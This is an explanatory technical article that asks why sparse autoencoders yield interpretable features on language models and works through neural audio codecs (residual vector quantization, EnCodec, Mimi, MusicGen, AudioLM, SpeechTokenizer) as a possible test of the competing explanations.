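# Discrete audio codec tokens as a test of why sparse autoencoders succeed on text

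## Sparse autoencoders on text, and the rival explanations of their success

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds a vector from inside a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers train SAEs on language models because people can often name what a direction responds to. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found one direction that responds to apostrophes and another that responds to words beginning with "w". The SAE learned these without labels, by training only to rebuild vectors from a few directions at a time.

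Why SAEs work on text is less settled. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens from a finite list, and most of those tokens already mean something to a human reader. Either property could explain the success of SAEs, as could something else the model learns. Audio can separate the two properties. Neural codecs such as SoundStream, EnCodec and Mimi use a trained encoder and quantizer to compress sound into tokens from a finite list, and a trained decoder to rebuild the sound. A single codec token rarely means much to anybody, so an SAE trained on codec tokens has data that is discrete like text but lacks most of the meaning that text tokens have.

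### From text to activation vectors

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses this number to look up a vector, the token's embedding, which is the same wherever the token appears. In Pythia-70M, a small open model that Cunningham's group studied, these vectors have 512 entries. The model then passes them through a stack of layers. Some parts of a layer bring in information from earlier positions in the text, other parts work on each position alone, and every part adds its result to the vector at that position. This running sum is called the residual stream. It holds little more than the embedding in the earliest layers, and by the last layers it holds what the model needs to predict the next token. An activation vector is the value of the residual stream at one position and one layer.

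The individual entries of such a vector are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One likely cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap causes little interference as long as few features are active at once.

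A researcher can train a linear probe, a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples to read a property, such as whether the text is French, from the vector. But the researcher has to think of the property first, whereas an SAE needs no labels and produces its own list of candidate properties.

### The equations, with a small example

In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the encoder turns an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries into a list $z$ of $n$ feature activations, where $n$ is much larger than $d$. It subtracts a learned offset $c$, multiplies by a weight matrix $E$, adds a bias $b$ for each feature, and replaces negative numbers with zero, a step called ReLU:

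$$z = \text{ReLU}(E(x - c) + b)$$

The decoder multiplies this list by a second matrix, $D$, and adds the offset back, which gives the reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$\hat{x} = Dz + c$$

Each column of $D$ is one direction in the dictionary, and an SAE feature is one entry of $z$ together with its direction. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values in $z$ scaled by $\lambda$, so every active feature increases the loss.

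Suppose an activation vector is $x = (1.2,\ 1.7)$ and the dictionary has three directions, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Let the encoder use the same three directions, with $c$ at zero. The dot products of $x$ with these directions are 1.2, 1.7 and 2.08. If the encoder biases are −1.8, −1.8 and 0, ReLU sets the first two features to zero, which leaves $z = (0, 0, 2.08)$. The reconstruction is 2.08 times $d_3$, or $(1.248,\ 1.664)$, with a squared error of 0.0036. The SAE could have rebuilt $x$ exactly as 1.2 times $d_1$ plus 1.7 times $d_2$, but the sparsity penalty would have been larger. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the total loss is 0.29 for the exact solution and about 0.21 for the one-feature solution. Training therefore favors the one-feature solution, even though its reconstruction is slightly wrong.

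The L1 penalty has a side effect, which is that it shrinks all activations toward zero, including those that ought to be large. Gao's group therefore prefer the TopK variant, which keeps the $k$ largest entries and zeroes the rest:

$$z = \text{TopK}(E(x - c))$$

The loss is then just the reconstruction error. With $k = 1$ the example gives the same result, because 2.08 is the largest of the three products. Another common variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature and zeroes any value below it.

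Real dictionaries are much larger. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained one with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, though Gao's group report that only 12 million of those features still became active.

### What counts as success

No single score measures how well a sparse autoencoder has succeeded. Bricken and colleagues looked for one and found nothing satisfactory. They ask instead that people can describe when a feature is active and what changing it does later in the network, and that the features together account for a good part of what the layer does. Later work has turned these criteria into measures of naming, steering and reconstruction.

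**Reconstruction** is the easiest to compute. Researchers fix the number of active features and report explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always guessing the average vector. Or they put the rebuilt vector back into the model and measure how much worse its next-token predictions become. The score on this second test depends heavily on the baseline. The GPT-4 dictionary of Gao and colleagues scores 98.2% on a scale where 0% means setting the activations to zero, but with the same dictionary in place, GPT-4 predicts about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The compute comparison is more informative, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well against it. Explained variance and prediction quality can also change separately. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable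 Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the Qwen3 family of models and found that allowing more active features hardly changed explained variance but generally improved the model's predictions.

**Naming** tests whether a feature has a description that predicts its behavior. In the procedure Cunningham and colleagues adopted, a language model writes a description from passages where the feature is active, then uses it to predict the feature's activation on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. For the first five features in one of their dictionaries, scores ranged from −0.11 ("actions performed by a subject or object") to 0.57 (the number 5, and some names). The feature for the letter "w" scored 0.55, and one for legal terms only 0.19. On average, SAE features scored higher than single neurons,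 random directions and two standard statistical decompositions in the early layers, but the advantage had nearly disappeared by the last layer. A description can also score well even when it is too broad. Gao's group describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the description "stop" scored well.

**Steering** means changing a feature to see how the model's output changes. When Cunningham's group removed the apostrophe feature from the residual stream, the model's prediction of "s", the letter that follows an apostrophe in "let's" and in possessives, fell most. They also edited a model to complete a sentence with a different person's name, which took fewer edits with SAE features than with principal components. Chosen features can push Qwen3 models into refusing requests, according to He et al., who use a rather crude test that counts a reply as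 a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry".

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give good reason to doubt that these measures rise and fall together. They built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, so that they could check which directions the SAEs found. When some directions were common and most were rare, as is likely in real models, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them found only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%. Almost all the directions they found were common ones.

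The same group then trained SAEs on real language models while holding part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. These constrained SAEs scored 0.87 on naming, against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 on a test of causal editing, against 0.72. In one version, a direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees from where it started, which leaves room for some learning. Even so, the result makes it hard to take a good score on any of the measures as proof that an SAE has found what the model uses.

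### Three accounts of why it works on text

According to the *discreteness account*, SAEs succeed on text because the vectors repeat. At the bottom of a language model, there are only as many different vectors as tokens in the vocabulary (leaving aside any information about position). If we scale these vectors to length one and give a TopK SAE one direction per token, each vector's dot product is 1 with its own direction and less than 1 with any other. With $k = 1$, the SAE therefore always selects the right feature and reconstructs the vector perfectly. This SAE is a lookup table in which each feature is a token detector, active on one token. In higher layers, the vectors no longer repeat exactly because they also carry context. But the layers add to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so some of the embedding tends to survive.

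According to the *token-meaning account*, repetition is not enough to explain why SAEs succeed on text, because a person or model also has to describe each feature. Somebody who looks at twenty passages where a feature is active and sees an apostrophe in each will write "apostrophes". If the apostrophe were replaced with a unit that has no name, the mathematics would stay the same, but that description would no longer be available. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (Paek, Zang and colleagues, 2025) assumes something similar. It argues that compressing audio obscures what its individual "tokens" mean, and treats this as an obstacle to carrying SAEs over from text.

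The *learned-structure account* holds that the interesting features come from what the model computes over context, regardless of its input units. Its best evidence on text is features that no single token could explain. Cunningham's group found one that is active on tokens inside parentheses and leads the model to predict a closing parenthesis. Any word can appear inside parentheses, so the feature must come from the context. The apostrophe feature is also selective, since other features in the same dictionary cover the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't". As evidence against this account, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that SAEs often get similar naming scores on trained transformers and on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing from context.

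That random-weights baseline is a way to test the learned-structure account without leaving text. For the other two accounts text offers no such test, because nearly every token that recurs is also one that a reader can recognize. Shuffling the token numbers would not help either. A model trained on the renumbered text would learn the same things under different numbers, and the meaning would return as soon as somebody decoded the passages. To separate the two accounts one needs other kinds of input:

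| | Units that mostly stand for something a person can name | Units that mostly do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Discrete** | Words and word pieces in text | Codec tokens |
| **Continuous** | Image patches large enough to show an eye or a wheel | Spectrogram frames (the energy in each frequency band over a brief moment); patches of a few pixels |

The columns overlap somewhat. A word piece such as "ing" means little alone, and some codecs train part of their token stream to follow speech sounds. The bottom row rules out the strongest form of the discreteness account, that nameable features need discrete input. *Position* (2025) recounts that early SAEs trained directly on images found interpretable features such as edges. Edges are simple, though, and discreteness might still make nameable features easier to find or inflate the scores.

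### What each account predicts for codec tokens

| | Reconstruction | Naming | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discreteness** | About as good as on text, if vectors repeat as often | Many token detectors, whose activity is easy to predict from the token | Turning up a feature acts like inserting its token |
| **Token-meaning** | No firm prediction | Much worse than on text; better where tokens follow speech sounds | Changes in the sound that listeners struggle to describe |
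| **Learned-structure** | No firm prediction | Better in the later layers of a trained transformer; absent from the random-weights baseline | Describable changes in speech or music, mostly from later layers |

The discreteness account's sharpest prediction is about reconstruction, and it applies best to single codewords and less well to their sums. Many codecs use residual vector quantization (RVQ), which describes each moment of sound with several tokens. Each codebook approximates the error left by the one before, and the chosen codewords are added together. The sum may seldom repeat exactly, even though each codeword in it does.

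The discreteness and token-meaning accounts disagree mainly about naming, which is also where the measurement is weakest. A description such as "active on token 417" could predict a feature's activity perfectly, and so score well, without making the feature interpretable in the ordinary sense, because it tells a person nothing about the sound. Language models are good at summarizing text, but Paek and colleagues judged in 2025 that audio models could not yet describe SAE features as reliably. A low naming score on codec tokens might therefore reflect the audio model's limitations and reveal little about the features. Linear probes avoid this problem by checking features against measured properties such as pitch or loudness, but they cover only the properties that somebody thought to measure.

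If the learned-structure account is right, an SAE should work less well on codec vectors than on the later layers of a transformer that reads codec tokens, because codec vectors have not yet passed through a transformer that models long stretches of sound. The SAE should still have some success on codec vectors, since the codec's encoder is itself a trained network and may have learned some structure.

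The accounts can all be true at once. Discreteness might explain the good reconstruction and the token detectors in early layers, token meaning might explain why those detectors are so easy to label on text, and learned structure might explain the parenthesis feature. In that case, SAEs on codec tokens should reconstruct well at every layer of a trained model, but find few nameable features near the input and more in deeper layers. If an SAE on codec tokens scored as well in the early layers as one on text, with feature descriptions that meant something to a listener, that would be strong evidence against the token-meaning account. Finding no nameable features even deep in a capable speech model would cast serious doubt on the learned-structure account.

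A full test would train SAEs of one design on two transformers of similar size, one that reads text and one that reads codec tokens. It would keep dictionary size and the number of active features fixed, repeat everything on copies with random weights, and report reconstruction, naming and steering for each. No published study appears to have done this. Paek's group probably came closest, training SAEs on two discrete codecs, EnCodec and WavTokenizer, and on the continuous audio encoder behind DiffRhythm, a music generator. Their comparison doesn't include text, and the codecs differ from the continuous encoder in many ways besides being discrete. They also trained their SAEs on the codecs' own vectors, not on a transformer that reads the tokens. For now the evidence has to come from separate studies of codecs, speech models and randomized transformers, which use different dictionaries and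 scoring methods.

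## How a neural codec turns sound into tokens

Digital sound is a list of numbers, called samples, that record the air pressure at a microphone over time. Most of the codecs discussed here work at 24,000 samples a second, so a spoken word takes up thousands of them. A transformer can read samples directly if each one is first rounded to a value from a short list. Volhejn (2025), in *Neural audio codecs*, tried this with 256 values and a small model that could take in 2,048 samples at once. At 16,000 samples a second, that is 128 milliseconds, which is shorter than most words. The model generated babble in a voice that kept changing, and took half an hour to produce ten seconds of it.

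A neural codec converts a recording's long list of audio samples into a much shorter list of tokens before a transformer processes it, with only a few tokens for each brief stretch of sound, called a frame.

### One frame, from waveform to codec vector

SoundStream was the first neural codec to use RVQ, which dates from the 1980s. Its encoder consists of convolutions, small filters that slide along the signal and compute each output from a short window of input. *SoundStream* (Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which four blocks of convolutions shorten the sequence by factors of 2, 4, 5 and 8. These multiply to 320, so the encoder produces one vector for every 320 samples, or 75 vectors a second. Each 320-sample frame lasts about 13 milliseconds.

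In *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression*, Défossez, Copet and colleagues (2022) kept the same factors for EnCodec and added two recurrent layers, which carry information forward from earlier frames. EnCodec's vectors have 128 entries, according to *EnCodecMAE* (2023), which builds another audio model on them.

Mimi, the codec of the spoken-dialogue model Moshi, has much longer frames. It shortens the sequence by factors of 4, 5, 6, 8 and 2, or 1,920 in all, which leaves 12.5 frames a second of 80 milliseconds each (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024, *Moshi*). Just before the quantizer, a small transformer adds context from ten seconds or more of earlier sound to each frame's 512-entry vector, so a listener who hears only those 80 milliseconds may miss what a token or an SAE feature responds to.

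The quantizer must now replace the vector with an entry from a finite list. The simplest method is to pick the nearest codeword in a single codebook, and Zeghidour's group show why it fails. At 6,000 bits a second and 75 frames a second, each frame gets 80 bits. A single codebook would need $2^{80}$ codewords, or about $10^{24}$, to use all 80. RVQ divides the 80 bits among eight codebooks with 1,024 codewords (10 bits) each. The codec then stores only 8,192 vectors but can still choose among $2^{80}$ combinations.

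RVQ starts with the encoder's vector $v$ as the first residual, so $r_1 = v$. At level $i$ it chooses the codeword in codebook $C_i$ that lies nearest to the current residual, subtracts it, and passes on what remains. Apart from counting the levels from zero, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, write the step the same way:

$$c_i = \underset{w \in C_i}{\arg\min}\ \|r_i - w\|_2^2, \qquad r_{i+1} = r_i - c_i$$

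After $N$ levels, the codec vector is the sum of the chosen codewords:

$$\hat{v} = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_N$$

The tokens are the index numbers of these codewords. A codec needs to store or send only these numbers, because the receiver has the same codebooks and can look up the codewords and add them. The codec vector is therefore a sum of a few vectors from a fixed list, which makes RVQ a kind of sparse code. The decoder, whose structure is roughly the encoder's in reverse, expands the sequence of codec vectors back into samples.

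### An example with two levels

Suppose the level-1 codebook contains (2, 1), (−2, 1) and (0, −2), with token numbers 1, 2 and 3. The level-2 codebook contains (0.25, 0), (−0.25, 0) and (0, 0.25), also numbered 1 to 3. RVQ treats two encoder vectors as follows:

| Encoder vector | Level-1 token | Residual | Level-2 token | Codec vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.3, 1.1) | 1, for (2, 1) | (0.3, 0.1) | 1, for (0.25, 0) | (2.25, 1) |
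| (−1.7, 1.05) | 2, for (−2, 1) | (0.3, 0.05) | 1, for (0.25, 0) | (−1.75, 1) |

The vectors lie far apart and get different level-1 tokens. They get the same level-2 token because each level-1 codeword was 0.3 too low in the first coordinate. The frames with level-2 token 1 come from all over the space and share only the direction in which their level-1 codewords fell short. A level-2 token specifies a correction, so the resulting sound also depends on the level-1 token.

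In a real codec, the same correction can change the output in different ways. Volhejn shows this with a two-level quantizer for small pictures of clothing, where two pictures had the token pairs (4, 3) and (30, 3). Level-2 token 3 shifted both vectors by the same amount, but it changed the decoded pictures differently because the decoder is not linear, so the effect of a shift depends on the starting point. Audio decoders are not linear either, so the same should be true of sound.

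RVQ also never revises an earlier choice, which makes it sensitive to small changes near the border between two level-1 codewords. Similar sounds usually share tokens, but with the codebooks above, the vector (1, −0.48) gets tokens 1 and 2, while the nearly identical (1, −0.52) gets tokens 3 and 3. The tokens for (1, −0.48) are also not the best available. Their codewords sum to (1.75, 1), which is slightly farther from the vector than (0, −1.75), a sum RVQ can no longer reach after its first step.

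### How training sets the codebooks

EnCodec's loss compares the decoded sound with the original sample by sample, and again through spectrograms at several time scales. It also includes terms that depend on discriminators, which are networks trained to distinguish decoded sound from real recordings. This part of the loss falls when the discriminators classify the decoded sound as real. No term refers to words, notes or speakers, so nothing in training directly favors tokens that a person could name. Mimi's loss does have a term that ties its level-1 tokens to a self-supervised speech model. In the Moshi paper, Défossez and colleagues tried training Mimi without the direct comparisons, keeping only the terms that depend on the discriminators. Automatic measures of fidelity became much worse, but listeners rated the sound much higher. Tokens from a codec trained this way can therefore be decoded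 into sound that seems right to listeners even though its waveform differs from the original.

The nearest-codeword step gets in the way of training. When the encoder's vector moves slightly, the nearest codeword usually stays the same, so the gradient through this step is zero almost everywhere and carries no information about how to improve the encoder. Codecs work around the problem with a straight-through gradient. *SpectroStream* (2025), which trains its quantizer largely as SoundStream does, replaces the quantized vector during training with

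$$v + \text{sg}(\hat{v} - v)$$

where sg, short for stop-gradient, leaves a value unchanged but makes the training procedure treat it as a constant. When the codec computes its output, $v$ cancels and the decoder receives $\hat{v}$. When training computes gradients, the part inside sg drops out, and the encoder receives the gradient at $\hat{v}$ as though no quantization had taken place. Volhejn points out that the resulting updates are only roughly right, and only while the encoder's vectors stay near the codewords.

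The commitment loss keeps them near. It adds up the squared distance between residual and codeword at every level:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{commit}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \|r_i - \text{sg}(c_i)\|_2^2$$

For the vector (2.3, 1.1) in the example, this comes to 0.10 at level 1 plus 0.0125 at level 2, or 0.1125. Since sg holds the codewords fixed, training can reduce the loss only by changing the encoder so that its vectors move closer to the codewords.

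Comparing an SAE trained on the encoder's continuous vectors with one trained on the codec vectors that replace them would test the discreteness account, but it would probably understate the effect of discreteness. The commitment loss has already pushed the continuous vectors toward the codewords, so they are closer to discrete than vectors from a network that never had a quantizer.

The codewords themselves need no gradient. Each one moves a little toward the mean of the residuals that the quantizer has just assigned to it. EnCodec uses a decay of 0.99, so in simplified form the update for a codeword $c$ with current mean $m$ is

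$$c \leftarrow 0.99\,c + 0.01\,m$$

If (2.3, 1.1) were the only residual in the current batch assigned to the codeword (2, 1), the codeword would move to (2.003, 1.001). Over many batches, the codeword settles near the center of the residuals closest to it, much as in k-means clustering, so it represents a typical residual rather than a recognizable sound.

Some codewords may start so far from the data that the quantizer never chooses them. SoundStream reduces this risk by initializing its codewords with k-means on the first batch. It also tracks how many frames are assigned to each codeword, and when the running average falls below 2, it replaces the codeword with a random frame from the current batch. DAC, a later reconstruction-only codec, projects vectors to a lower dimension for the codebook search and back afterwards, which increases the share of codewords in use. *Reconstruct! Don't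 Encode* (2026) still uses this method, with 16 dimensions for the search.

Quantizer dropout does more than any other part of training to make the early levels useful on their own. For each training example, SoundStream draws a number $n$ between 1 and $N$ and uses only the first $n$ levels. With eight levels, level 1 is used in every example and level 8 in one example out of eight. The codec therefore has to produce passable sound from level 1 alone and somewhat better sound from levels 1 and 2. Zeghidour and colleagues introduced the technique so that one model could serve any bitrate from 3 to 18 kilobits a second (kbps), depending on how many levels the user keeps. *SpectroStream* draws small numbers more often. Each value of $n$ in the lowest quarter is twice as likely as one in the next quarter and four times as likely as one in the upper half.

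Mimi's training also uses quantizer dropout, and it skips quantization altogether for half of the sequences. Its decoder can therefore work from continuous vectors as well as quantized ones.

### Bitrates, and the comparison with text

A codec's bitrate follows from three numbers:

$$\text{bitrate} = \text{frames per second} \times \text{codebooks} \times \log_2(\text{codewords per codebook})$$

EnCodec with eight codebooks of 1,024 codewords uses 75 × 8 × 10 = 6,000 bits a second, or 6 kbps. Mimi's eight codebooks have 2,048 codewords each, so a token takes 11 bits and Mimi uses 12.5 × 8 × 11 = 1,100 bits a second, or 1.1 kbps. Uncompressed sound at 24,000 samples a second and 16 bits per sample takes 384 kbps.

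| | SoundStream | EnCodec | Mimi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames per second | 75 | 75 | 12.5 |
| Length of a frame | 13.3 ms | 13.3 ms | 80 ms |
| Codebooks | 8 at 6 kbps | 2 to 32 | 8 |
| Codewords per codebook | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Bitrate | 3 to 18 kbps | 1.5 to 24 kbps | 1.1 kbps |
| Tokens per second | 600 at 6 kbps | 600 at 6 kbps | 100 |

These figures are for sound at 24,000 samples a second. EnCodec also has a stereo version at 48,000 samples a second, with 150 frames a second and up to 16 codebooks.

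*Discrete Audio Tokens*, a survey by Mousavi, Maimon and colleagues (2025), lists DAC at 75 frames a second and SpeechTokenizer at 50, with Mimi's frame rate among the lowest. BigCodec has 80 frames a second and a single codebook, so it produces one token per frame. This makes its output closer in form to text, and its tokens are never corrections to other tokens.

Mimi divides its eight codebooks between two quantizers that both take the encoder's output. Level 1 is a quantizer of its own, levels 2 to 8 form a separate RVQ, and the codec adds the two results. Défossez and colleagues explain in the Moshi paper that they split the quantizer because training level 1 to match a speech model's output made it worse at describing sound, and in an ordinary RVQ the other levels would have had to make up for that. Level 2 therefore corrects level 1 in EnCodec but not in Mimi, where it starts its own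 sequence, so a study can't treat the two as equivalent. The lesson of the two-level example applies to Mimi only from level 3 on.

Text is far more compact than any of these codecs. The Moshi paper puts English speech at about 3 to 4 text tokens a second, so Mimi produces 25 to 33 times as many tokens for the same speech, and EnCodec at 6 kbps produces 150 to 200 times as many. One text token lasts as long as three or four Mimi frames, or about 19 to 25 EnCodec frames. Moshi's text vocabulary has 32,000 entries, or about 15 bits per token, so text takes 45 to 60 bits a second, compared with 1,100 for Mimi. Much of the extra data encodes things that a transcript leaves out, such as the voice, its intonation and the noise in the room. Word-like features are therefore a small part of what codec tokens carry, and a researcher has to look across several frames to find them.

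Codec tokens are also less tied to a language than text tokens. *Human-1 by Josh Talks* (2026) adapted Moshi to Hindi and had to replace the text tokenizer, because its vocabulary was made for English and doesn't cover the Devanagari script. It kept Mimi unchanged, because Mimi already reconstructed Hindi speech well enough. A token that encodes a correction to a sound can be used in either language.

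### How a transformer reads several tokens per frame

A text model reads one token at each position, but most codecs produce several per frame. The simplest solution is to flatten them, placing all the tokens of frame 1 in order, then all those of frame 2. Volhejn did this with a homemade codec of eight levels, which turned every 128 samples into eight tokens. The sequence was 16 times shorter than the list of samples, so the same small transformer could take in about two seconds of sound. Trained on ten times as much speech as before, it produced what sounded like muffled reading aloud, with believable intonation but no intelligible words. Flattening keeps the tokens separate, which is convenient for an SAE, but it loses much of the codec's reduction in sequence length. EnCodec at 6 kbps would need 600 positions for each second of sound.

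The usual alternative is to give each frame one position and add up its tokens. The model has a separate embedding table for each codebook level. If $q_{s,k}$ is the level-$k$ token at step $s$, $E_k$ the table for that level, and $p_s$ a vector that marks the position, then the transformer's input is

$$x_s = \sum_{k=1}^{K} E_k[q_{s,k}] + p_s$$

Each level needs its own table because token 417 at level 1 and token 417 at level 2 are unrelated entries in different lists. EnCodec already came with a small transformer of this kind, whose predictions of the next frame's tokens could be used to compress the stream by up to another 40%. *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet, Kreuk and colleagues, 2023) used the same summed input for MusicGen, which generates music from a written description.

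The sum $x_s$ resembles a codec vector in that both add one entry per level. But the transformer learns its embedding tables from scratch to predict tokens, while the codec uses its codebooks to reconstruct sound, so two nearly identical codewords might have quite different embeddings. Mimi's codewords also have 256 dimensions, compared with 4,096 for Moshi's embeddings. Results from SAEs on codec vectors therefore don't necessarily apply to the bottom layer of a transformer.

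The bottom layer also differs from that of a text model. MusicGen uses a version of EnCodec with 50 frames a second and four codebooks of 2,048 codewords each. Its tables hold 8,192 embeddings for audio tokens, about as many as a small text vocabulary, but each input vector is a sum of four embeddings, one from each codebook, so there are $2^{44}$, or roughly 18 trillion, possible sums. An SAE with one direction for each distinct input vector would suffice at the bottom of a text model but is infeasible here.

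Generating tokens raises a further problem, because the tokens within a frame depend on each other. Suppose the next frame is equally likely to have the tokens (5, 9) or (6, 2). A model that picks the two tokens simultaneously and independently will choose 5 or 6 at random and 9 or 2 at random. Half of its frames will be (5, 2) or (6, 9), which never occur in real sound. EnCodec's small transformer ignores this dependence with little harm, since it only estimates probabilities for compression. A model that generates music bases each new frame on its own earlier output, so its mistakes accumulate.

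MusicGen's answer is the delay pattern. At step $s$, the model handles the level-$k$ token of frame $s - k + 1$, so each level runs one step behind the level before it:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 1** | frame 1 | frame 2 | frame 3 | frame 4 | frame 5 |
| **Level 2** | empty | frame 1 | frame 2 | frame 3 | frame 4 |
| **Level 3** | empty | empty | frame 1 | frame 2 | frame 3 |
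| **Level 4** | empty | empty | empty | frame 1 | frame 2 |

When the model predicts the level-2 token of frame 4 at step 5, that frame's level-1 token from step 4 is already in its input, so it can predict a correction that fits. Thirty seconds of music take about 1,500 steps, instead of the 6,000 that flattening would take. The drawback, as *Stack-and-Delay* (2023) points out, is that the model starts each new frame with only partial information about the previous one. At step 5, for instance, it predicts the level-1 token of frame 5 when the only token of frame 4 in its input is the level-1 token.

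The delay also matters for SAEs. The input at step 5 adds up tokens from frames 5, 4, 3 and 2, which together span 80 milliseconds. Even at the start of MusicGen's residual stream, a vector therefore combines information from several frames. Anyone naming an SAE feature by listening to clips where it is active needs to account for this offset when cutting them.

Moshi uses two transformers. The temporal transformer, which has 7 billion parameters, takes one step per frame. It reads the summed embeddings of the preceding steps and produces a context vector. The depth transformer, which has only six layers, then predicts the frame's audio tokens one after another, using the context vector and the tokens it has already chosen for that frame. This avoids impossible pairs without lengthening the sequence that the temporal transformer reads, which has 12.5 steps per second even though Mimi produces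 100 tokens per second. Moshi still delays levels 2 to 8 by one or two steps behind level 1, because this noticeably improves its speech. An SAE can be trained on the temporal transformer, which gives one vector per frame with minutes of context behind it, or on the depth transformer, which gives one vector per token.

Recent work such as *RetroThinker* (2026) still builds on this design, but Moshi is a poor test of the token-meaning account because both its training and its input include text. Its temporal transformer began as Helium, a text-only language model, and half of the batches in the first stage of speech training contained only text. Its input at each step is 17 tokens: eight for the user's voice, eight for its own, and one text token that transcribes Moshi's speech. If an SAE found a feature for questions about food, for example, that feature might not depend on the codec tokens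 at all.

MusicGen comes closer to meeting the test's requirements. Its transformer receives the written description separately from the audio tokens, and Copet and colleagues left the description out a fifth of the time during training. The model can therefore run on codec tokens alone, though the descriptions still influenced what it learned in training.

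## What each codebook level encodes

A reconstruction-only codec's loss has no term that assigns a particular kind of information to a particular level. Distilled codecs such as SpeechTokenizer and Mimi add such a term, and their level 1 follows speech sounds much more closely than EnCodec's does. The idea of separating two kinds of information came from an earlier system that used two separate models.

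### Two kinds of token in AudioLM

*AudioLM* (Borsos, Marinier and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that continues short recordings of speech or piano music, using transformers that work with two sets of tokens. The acoustic tokens come from SoundStream, with 12 levels and 50 frames a second. The "semantic" tokens come from w2v-BERT, a self-supervised speech model, which means it is trained on recordings without transcripts. It learns by predicting hidden stretches of sound from their surroundings, so it picks up which sounds tend to occur together and can ignore most details of the waveform. Its outputs are continuous vectors, so Borsos and colleagues sorted the vectors from an intermediate layer, 25 a second, into 1,024 clusters with k-means and used each vector's cluster number as its token.

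They compared the two sets on phonetic discrimination, measured by ABX error rate, and on sound quality, measured by ViSQOL. Each ABX test uses two recordings of one short sound sequence, such as "bit", and one of a sequence that differs in the middle, such as "bet". The error rate is how often the first "bit" lies closer to "bet" than to the other "bit", and guessing gives 50%. ViSQOL automatically estimates how similar a rebuilt recording sounds to the original, and higher scores are better.

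| Tokens | Bits per second | ABX error, one speaker | ABX error, two speakers | ViSQOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Semantic" | 250 | 6.7% | 7.6% | 1.1 |
| "Semantic" | 6,000 | 5.6% | 6.2% | 1.4 |
| SoundStream, levels 1 to 4 | 2,000 | 22.4% | 28.7% | 3.3 |
| SoundStream, levels 1 to 12 | 6,000 | 17.8% | 26.6% | 3.9 |

The "semantic" tokens reconstruct sound poorly even with as many bits as SoundStream, so the difference comes from what each model learned to keep. Adding more bits does little to change this difference.

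Borsos and colleagues also took the "semantic" tokens of real recordings and had AudioLM generate acoustic tokens to go with them. Most of the words were preserved, with a speech recognizer getting 6.0% of them wrong, compared with 2.5% in the original recordings. The original voice was mostly lost. A classifier choosing among 291 speakers identified the right one 3.2% of the time, compared with 100% for SoundStream's own reconstructions and 0.3% for guessing. When the group generated several versions from the same "semantic" tokens, the voices and background noise varied widely but rhythm and intonation hardly changed. They concluded that "semantic" tokens carry most of the prosody, the melody and timing of speech. They based this on informal listening, and AudioLM might instead have produced a typical intonation for the same words each time.

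A transformer trained on the acoustic tokens alone, by contrast, kept the voice and recording conditions of a four-second prompt, but its continuations often resembled babbling.

AudioLM generates SoundStream's levels in two stages, first levels 1 to 4 and then levels 5 to 12. According to the paper, the early levels recover the speaker's identity and the recording conditions, leaving only fine detail for the rest. The ViSQOL scores fit this, since four levels reach 3.3 and all twelve reach 3.9, but they don't show which properties each level encodes.

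### Distillation into a single codec

AudioLM's two sets of tokens partly repeat each other, and its transformers run in sequence, so each can pass its mistakes to the next. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SpeechTokenizer*, put both kinds of information into one codec by distillation, which trains one network to imitate another. Their teacher is HuBERT, a self-supervised speech model like w2v-BERT. The codec has the usual reconstruction losses plus one term that applies only to level 1:

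$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \log \sigma\big(\cos(h_d, s_d)\big)$$

$s_d$ is the sequence of values of entry $d$ of HuBERT's output over a recording, $h_d$ is the matching sequence that a learned linear map computes from the level-1 codewords, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The cosine is 0 when the two sequences are unrelated and 1 when they are proportional, so an entry's contribution falls from 0.69 to 0.31 as the cosine rises from 0 to 1. The later levels have no such term and encode what remains after level 1, which Zhang and colleagues expected to be mainly the voice and manner of speaking.

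SpeechTokenizer rebuilds speech well. Listeners rated it 90.6 out of 100, compared with 79.9 for EnCodec and 91.5 for the original recordings, although EnCodec scored slightly higher on ViSQOL (4.37 to 4.30). The listening test favors SpeechTokenizer somewhat, because its training data and the test recordings came from the same audiobook corpus.

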